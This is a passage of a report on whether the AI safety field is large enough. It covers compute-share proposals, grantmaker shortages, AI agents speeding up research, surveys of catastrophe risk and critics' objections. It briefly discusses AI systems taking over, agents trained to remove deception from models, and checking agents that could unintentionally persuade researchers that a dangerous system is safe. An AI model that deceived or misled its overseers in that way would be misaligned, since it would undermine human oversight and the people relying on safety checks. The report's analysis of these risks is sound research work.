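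Proposals from 2026 mostly use shares of computing power instead of budgets. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for building better models. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted that compute, and rise once the system worked.

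The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code, because a regulator could rarely tell safety research from ordinary research. A company that used the safety compute to improve its products would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best models and methods out of published experiments, which would make the research less useful.

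Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead consider limiting the compute used for research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, while the share for non-capabilities research, which includes safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI progress by about a year, and say that this would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over.

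In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit 25 per cent of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of building a plant. The comparison is loose because engineers know which systems make a reactor safe and can price them. The post calls 25 per cent obviously not enough.

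| Proposal or figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% | Compute |
| Anthropic's actual use, July 2026 | About 6% | Research compute, for one week |

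The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, 6 per cent of its research compute would cost about $1.6 billion a year, and a quarter of all its compute would cost about $10 billion.

The think tank IFP wants more safety work but would use conditional incentives rather than a fixed minimum. It would first define which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. Only companies that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources towards safety or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids imposing costs before there is a danger, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

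Gan has tried to estimate how much devoting a larger share of compute to safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the main scenario, which takes its risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a company devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the increase early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, so they have the same weakness as Jones's curve.

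No company or law seems to have adopted a binding minimum share. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge came closest, but the company reportedly never delivered it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should start by regularly reporting how they use their compute and having outside auditors check the reports, because a minimum share can't be enforced unless it can be verified.

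## Could the field make good use of more people and money?

The field could probably make good use of more people and money, but it depends on which people and whose money. The field has more junior researchers than it can supervise, and staff at its largest funder say they can't find good uses for money fast enough. Experienced researchers, managers and founders are harder to get.

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money or staff a field can use well. Suppose a research group has one senior researcher, who can supervise ten juniors. A supervised junior produces a useful result every year, and an unsupervised junior produces one every five years.

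| Group | People | Results a year |
|---|---|---|
| One senior, ten juniors | 11 | 10 |
| One senior, twenty juniors | 21 | 12 |
| Two seniors, twenty juniors | 22 | 20 |

Returns diminish steeply with the second ten juniors, who cost as much as the first ten but add only two results, so each extra result costs five times as much. Hiring a second senior researcher then adds eight results by itself. A headcount, or a neglectedness score based on one, gives all of these recruits the same weight.

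Money can't quickly fix a shortage of senior researchers, because they take years to train, and hiring one from another safety group leaves that group with one fewer.

### Which people are scarce

The hiring review from spring 2026 is the broadest account of these shortages. It found plenty of junior researchers, since fellowships produce far more of them than the field's senior people can guide. Employers therefore look for recruits who can work without supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become senior. The review judged research managers especially hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher.

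Operations staff are scarce for a different reason. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from other industries, but a programme manager or head of operations usually needs to know the field, and candidates tend to have either the commitment or the experience, but not both. Generalist jobs may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, and an empty head-of-operations post can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers. The review also suggests that leaders may be scarce, but it found no solid evidence that the field lacks founders.

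The author had worked in AI safety for only four months and acknowledged the weaknesses in the evidence. Much of it came from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, some was unpublished or anecdotal, and the fullest source on policy jobs dated from 2023. Most of the evidence is also employers' accounts of how hard it is to hire, and employers in many fields say the same. Figures on how long vacancies stay open would be better evidence.

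After more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior people in the field, Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, also suggested that the biggest bottleneck was mentoring and management, not junior recruitment. Money was tight then as well. Coefficient's AI safety commitments have since grown about sixfold, but employers still report a shortage of mentors and managers.

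### Too few people to give the money away

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers in the world. Hazell had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as an AI safety grantmaker. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raised it to between 70 and 90.

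If 30 to 60 people handle the $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion that funders will probably commit in 2026, each is responsible for $23 million to $63 million. Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Coefficient's evaluations regularly take months.

Funders have been hiring, but from a small base. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. Mendel (2025) reported in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that Coefficient's technical AI safety team had tripled in size but still had only three grant investigators. The team's grants grew about as fast as its staff, and Mendel thought they did about as much good per dollar as before. If so, returns had not yet started to fall, though Mendel was on the team and was judging its own grants.

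The gifts expected from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation would give grantmakers much more work. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker there to move at least $30 million in the first year (lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). At that rate, distributing the new money would take another 60 to 170 grantmakers, at least as many as there are now.

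But the amount of money one grantmaker can give out isn't fixed. Funders can give out a lot of money with few staff by making a few very large grants, such as Coefficient's to Resolution, though it's too early to know whether these were good grants.

### Doubts about the shortage

Muehlhauser, Hazell and Mendel all wrote to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Readers of Muehlhauser's post pushed back hard.

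The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, among them METR, MATS and Apollo Research. Alexander, who has evaluated grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient couldn't do what that fund does, which is to give temporary evaluators a month or two to pick groups that seem good and short of money. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

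- It wants money from other donors, so that it depends less on Coefficient.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Its needs grew after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every group every few months.
- It is waiting for a review.

Only the last two are staff shortages. More grantmakers wouldn't help with the first, and the second is a choice about standards.

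Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, extrapolated McAleese's roster to about 1,400 people and divided by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 safety workers per grantmaker. At about ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would handle roughly three grants, and many safety workers are at companies or government institutes that need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the comparison should include everyone who could work on safety if funded. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, because he thought that number was almost unlimited.

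The disagreement depends largely on how grantmakers spend their time. Passive grantmaking means assessing the proposals that arrive, while active grantmaking means deciding what the field lacks, finding someone to build it and helping that person start, which takes far more time per dollar. Coefficient has moved towards active grantmaking because, as staff explain in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support.

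Aaron Scher pointed out that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are scarce, more grantmakers help only if active grantmaking works, and that otherwise some of them should do safety work themselves. The evidence that active grantmaking works is a handful of success stories, and nobody has published a list of the attempts that failed. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing and, after several conversations, received $1 million for a more ambitious project, which became the software-verification company Theorem.

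The hiring also drew complaints. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. A month later a rejected candidate posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications. Both could be true if few of the 1,500 were suitable, but outsiders can't check. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient often ends a hiring round with too few people above its bar, and that it keeps the bar high partly because managers' time is scarce. Mendel expected lower standards to do slow, diffuse damage, but conceded that Coefficient might have the balance wrong. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore partly a result of Coefficient's high bar, which it could lower if leaving money unspent became harmful enough.

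Fellowships reject the great majority of applicants, yet many accept fewer people than they have room for. The hiring review's author suspects that fellowships turn away many promising people more or less at random, since some receive thousands of applications and reviewers can spend very little time on each.

### Projects the main funder avoids

More money could be useful straight away if it came from a donor other than Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours notes that donors can stop grantmakers from funding work the grantmakers believe in, as happened when Good Ventures withdrew from some of Coefficient's sub-causes. Todd wrote in 2024 that worries about public relations might also rule out some grants. He guessed that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same amount given to Open Philanthropy.

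Other gaps come from grantmakers' lack of expertise. A commenter on Mendel's post, who had spoken to Coefficient three times, thought that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical background to judge work on the hardest alignment problems. The commenter had sent Coefficient a list of about ten people who could, many of whom didn't want to leave research but would have made grants part-time. A critic of the field's policy funding similarly complains that grantmaking teams have four academic types for every political advocate, so nobody turns researchers' ideas into bills.

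On this evidence, the field could probably use a few hundred million dollars more a year without much waste, especially if the money came from new donors and went to groups that already work well. It could not use anything like the $100 billion a year that Jones thinks the United States could justify. If each grantmaker handled $30 million a year, distributing that much would take more than 3,300 of them, three times as many people as McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

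### What a headcount means when AI does some of the research

AI systems now produce results at the AI companies too, whereas the example at the start of this section assumed that only people do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) at over $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October it was $2,400, according to a second OpenAI report with the same title, published in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day.

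At $2,400 a day, 230 working days cost $552,000, almost exactly the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower than its list prices, but counting only human researchers now leaves out a very large part of the labor that goes into research.

The number of extra researchers the agents are worth is much harder to estimate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives October's average as 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, but that measures how long the agents ran. The agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, each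 person produces about 1.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6).

Estimates from Anthropic run much higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what that implies for labour. The model assumes that researchers' labour, *L*, and computing for experiments, *C*, matter equally:

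rate of new ideas ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

Ideas must arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also comes from growth in training compute. That takes four to nine times as much labour if *C* is unchanged. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about ten times as much.

| Basis | Increase | What increased |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey | 1.7 times | Output per person, as a hypothetical trade |
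| METR on Anthropic | 1.9 times | Speed at which models improve |
| Cotra's model | About 10 times | Effective research labour |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra | About 12 times | Output per person |

AI agents would shift the balance between safety and capabilities research if they helped one side more than the other. On McAleese's strict count, the four leading companies have roughly 31 other researchers for each full-time safety worker. If agents made everyone ten times as productive, the ratio would stay at 31. If they made the other researchers ten times as productive and safety workers only twice as productive, the same staff would be equivalent to a ratio of 155.

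There is some evidence that agents can do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults such as deception out of a model, one fault at a time. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. But the humans had one attempt, while the agents could keep improving their benchmark scores. Existing tests can also measure these faults, unlike the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

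Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The headline doesn't give the size of the gap, but even a modest one would worsen the ratio.

AI agents give the field a way to spend more money without hiring. Buying McAleese's 604 technical staff as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost about $330 million a year at list prices. But agents also need supervision. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Someone experienced has to choose the problem and check the answer, and the field is short of experienced people.

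Using more agents to do the checking may not help much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and that they could, without intending to deceive, persuade researchers that a dangerous system is safe. If a reviewer misses a certain flaw one time in five, three independent reviewers would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes would all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

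## Is the field too small for what is at stake?

The field is probably too small if advanced AI carries even a modest risk of catastrophe and more work would lower that risk. Many people reject one of those conditions, and some critics think the field is already too large or does harm. Only a few of these disputes could be settled with a more accurate headcount.

The case for a larger field, often called the argument from neglectedness, goes like this:

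1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm, possibly including human extinction.
2. Few people work on preventing that harm.
3. More people would make the harm less likely.
4. So more people should work on it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because recruits would otherwise do other useful work. The argument also needs them to do more good in AI safety than in their next-best job, and the field's small size isn't enough to show that they would. For example, a field with almost no workers isn't too small if the problem it addresses doesn't exist.

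There is a little evidence that the work helps. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers estimated the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They put the chance at 12 per cent if people try to reduce the risk and over 20 per cent if they don't, so they think such efforts would cut it by at least two fifths. But these estimates cover everything companies and governments might do, and they don't show what the next thousand recruits would add.

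### How large is the danger?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. These figures cover only the 59 people who agreed to publish their answers.

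The organisers mostly invited people who already thought the risk was serious, and one critic guessed that the guest list represented only about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The question also didn't mention AI, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment much more likely.

Estimates of the risk from AI can vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was about 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their mean was 16 per cent and their median 5 per cent.

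The table compares the leaders' answer with estimates from other groups. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament described by 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus figure from *The Economics of p(doom)*, and the 2026 expert figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
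| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | 5% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from AI | About 3% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100, from AI | 3% |
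| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

These groups were not all forecasting the same event. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction, and permanent disempowerment might not kill anyone.

Some scientists think the danger is close to zero. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called fears of extinction "preposterous", arguing that engineers can design AI to be safe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. This could be because reading the research makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to read it.

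Track records don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasters on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Even a low estimate of the risk can justify a larger field. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters who gave that figure still thought AI was a priority for extra resources. The argument fails at this step only for people who, like LeCun, think the risk is negligible.

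The size of the risk still matters far more than the accuracy of the headcount. If each recruit removes the same small fraction of the risk, a recruit is worth 66 times as much if the risk is 25 per cent as if it is 0.38 per cent. The real gap is smaller, because the two figures describe different outcomes, but replacing the 0.38 per cent with the tournament experts' 3 per cent still gives a factor of eight. The difference between a field of 1,100 people and one of 3,000 changes a recruit's value less than threefold.

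### How many people would be enough?

McAleese has suggested that the field needs at least a few thousand FTEs, based on the size of comparable past projects. The staff numbers for those projects came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

| Project | People |
|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
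| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | 3,000 researchers |
| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | 2,000 engineers, 5,000 staff in total |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, since 1994 | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators |
| Apollo programme | 400,000 |

McAleese treated Newton and Apollo as extremes and concluded from the other four that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. That seems true, but most of these projects are famous because they worked, though ITER is still unfinished after 20 years. A fair test would also include projects of the same size that failed.

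The comparison also leaves out how long each project lasted. If 3,000 researchers worked on the human genome for all 13 years, they put in 39,000 person-years, which would take a field of 1,100 people about 35 years. The vaccine's 2,000 researchers put in at most 2,000 person-years in 2020, which would take the same field less than two years. A reader replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to aim above the minimum, but it doesn't establish how far above.

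A better count could show whether the field has reached McAleese's minimum. 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work in the field, which would already meet that minimum, but it calls this far too few. It points out that the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental groups, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and that the World Health Organization has over 8,000.

Those comparisons give only a sense of scale. The WHO deals with many diseases, and its total includes administrators, whom many AI safety counts leave out. Comparisons with climate work have a similar problem. When a reader suggested one, another objected that official figures for "green jobs" mostly don't count researchers. The AI equivalent of someone who installs solar panels is perhaps an engineer who makes a chatbot more reliable, and counting such engineers would make the AI safety total many times larger.

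Comparisons with spending on trivial goods are even weaker evidence that the field is too small. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. This shows that the world could afford to spend more on safety, but the comparison would hold even if all the safety money were wasted.

Techdirt's *2023*, an article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's opposing claim that the half a billion dollars spent on existential risk from AI could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. This is a better comparison because it measures the spending against what the money could have achieved elsewhere. The safety work did more good than malaria work would have only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 80,000.

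*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* compares spending on AI risk with the American military budget and explicitly assumes that spending 10 per cent more would cut the risk by at least 5 per cent. That is fifty times the effect in Jones's most cautious example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) instead takes a famous success as its model. The physicists who built the atomic bomb could test whether it worked, but AI safety researchers have no agreed test for whether a system more capable than they are is safe.

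### Does existential risk already get too much money and attention?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that claims of existential risk are overblown. She says that technology leaders advertise unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

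*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes a similar case from the policy record. American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 don't mention the collapse of society. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' warning of extinction, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The timing gives the argument some support, but ChatGPT also came out between those dates and gave politicians their own reasons to think about more powerful systems.

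Weiss-Blatt thinks a few donors have given the field a lot of money. She wrote in early 2024 that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "x-risk" movement since 2014. By November 2025 her estimate had passed $1 billion, according to Roytburg's Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Her earlier figure excludes work on fairness, privacy and jobs, as McAleese's does, so the critics and the advocates roughly agree on the amounts. The funders will probably commit more in 2026 alone than her total for the whole period. Advocates still think the money is tiny beside the cloud companies' $730 billion.

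Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that some wealthy people believing in a risk isn't an argument against it. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which suggests that the donors haven't bought public opinion. He is right that the source of the money doesn't make the claims false. But Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the movement is run from the top has some support, because one organisation gives more than half the philanthropic money.

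Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine a country that ignores its aviation experts and pays recent graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Meanwhile, ordinary drones keep hitting passenger jets. The analogy assumes that catastrophe from AI is as absurd as the dogs, which the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives reason to doubt. Greenwood's complaint about who sets the priorities doesn't depend on that assumption, because a small group with rich donors can decide which harms governments hear about even if the harm it fears is real.

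Headcounts are a poor guide to that kind of influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube videos in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on one video that it paid an established creator to make with it.

A better count could test one of the critics' claims, that work on existential risk crowds out work on present harms. Ethics papers were still almost as numerous as safety papers at the main AI conferences in 2025, so the research hasn't disappeared. The main funding estimates leave out present harms, so they can't show whether that work lost money as safety funding grew. A yearly series covering both would help, but it wouldn't settle which harms deserve more funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level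 AI the only focus.

### Could a larger field do harm?

Some people who fear a catastrophe think technical safety work makes it more likely. Training on human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into products that customers wanted. Safety teams can also make a company look responsible while it builds more powerful systems. People from the safety community also helped found some of the leading AI companies.

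One critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in product development and technical support, without warning applicants about the companies' record. The critic thought safety researchers at these companies could never keep pace with the growth of the AI systems and would mainly serve as good publicity. 80,000 Hours removed one listing and kept most of the rest.

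Another forum user replied that people inside a company can see what it is doing, influence the colleagues who build its models, and blow the whistle. The critic agreed that these things would matter, but only if somebody did them. Jan Leike in 2024 and Jacob Coxon in 2026 criticised their employers publicly, although each did so when he resigned.

If the critics are right about even a minority of the field, its size could be a misleading guide to its effect on risk. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 safety workers each lower the risk by one unit and the other 200 each raise it by five. The field as a whole then raises the risk by 200 units, and doubling it with the same mix would double that increase. If the 200 raised the risk by only one unit each, the field would lower it by 600 units. The headcount is 1,000 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

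A donor who shares the worry can still choose which parts of the field to fund. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, for example, favours advocacy for rules to pause or slow AI development over alignment research.

### Do rules and independence matter more than size?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. On this view, hiring another thousand researchers would achieve little if companies could ignore their findings.

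People disagree about how much law already applies to AI. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and works with ControlAI, says in a 2026 documentary that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) calls this false because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and employment all cover AI. But those laws mostly govern what a company does with a system, and Leahy was talking about developing one.

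Many of the field's leaders also seem to think technical research isn't the main gap. The summit organisers asked attendees to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were among the top choices. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards giving fewer resources to the risk of AI systems taking over, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards giving more. These averages are hard to interpret because some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

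Rules still need people to draft them, test models and inspect companies. The UK institute needs more than 100 technical staff for its testing and research alone. A treaty would be much less useful without trained inspectors to verify compliance. Relying more on rules would therefore mostly change the mix of staff needed, and perhaps increase the total.

Researchers' independence is easier to measure. By McAleese's count, 85 of the 604 technical safety staff, or 14 per cent, work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Replacing those 85 with Olson's broader count of 373 raises the share to 42 per cent, and the true share is likely to be in between. Many of the others depend on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. A list of each person's employer and main funder would show how many researchers could criticise an AI company or that donor without risking their salary.
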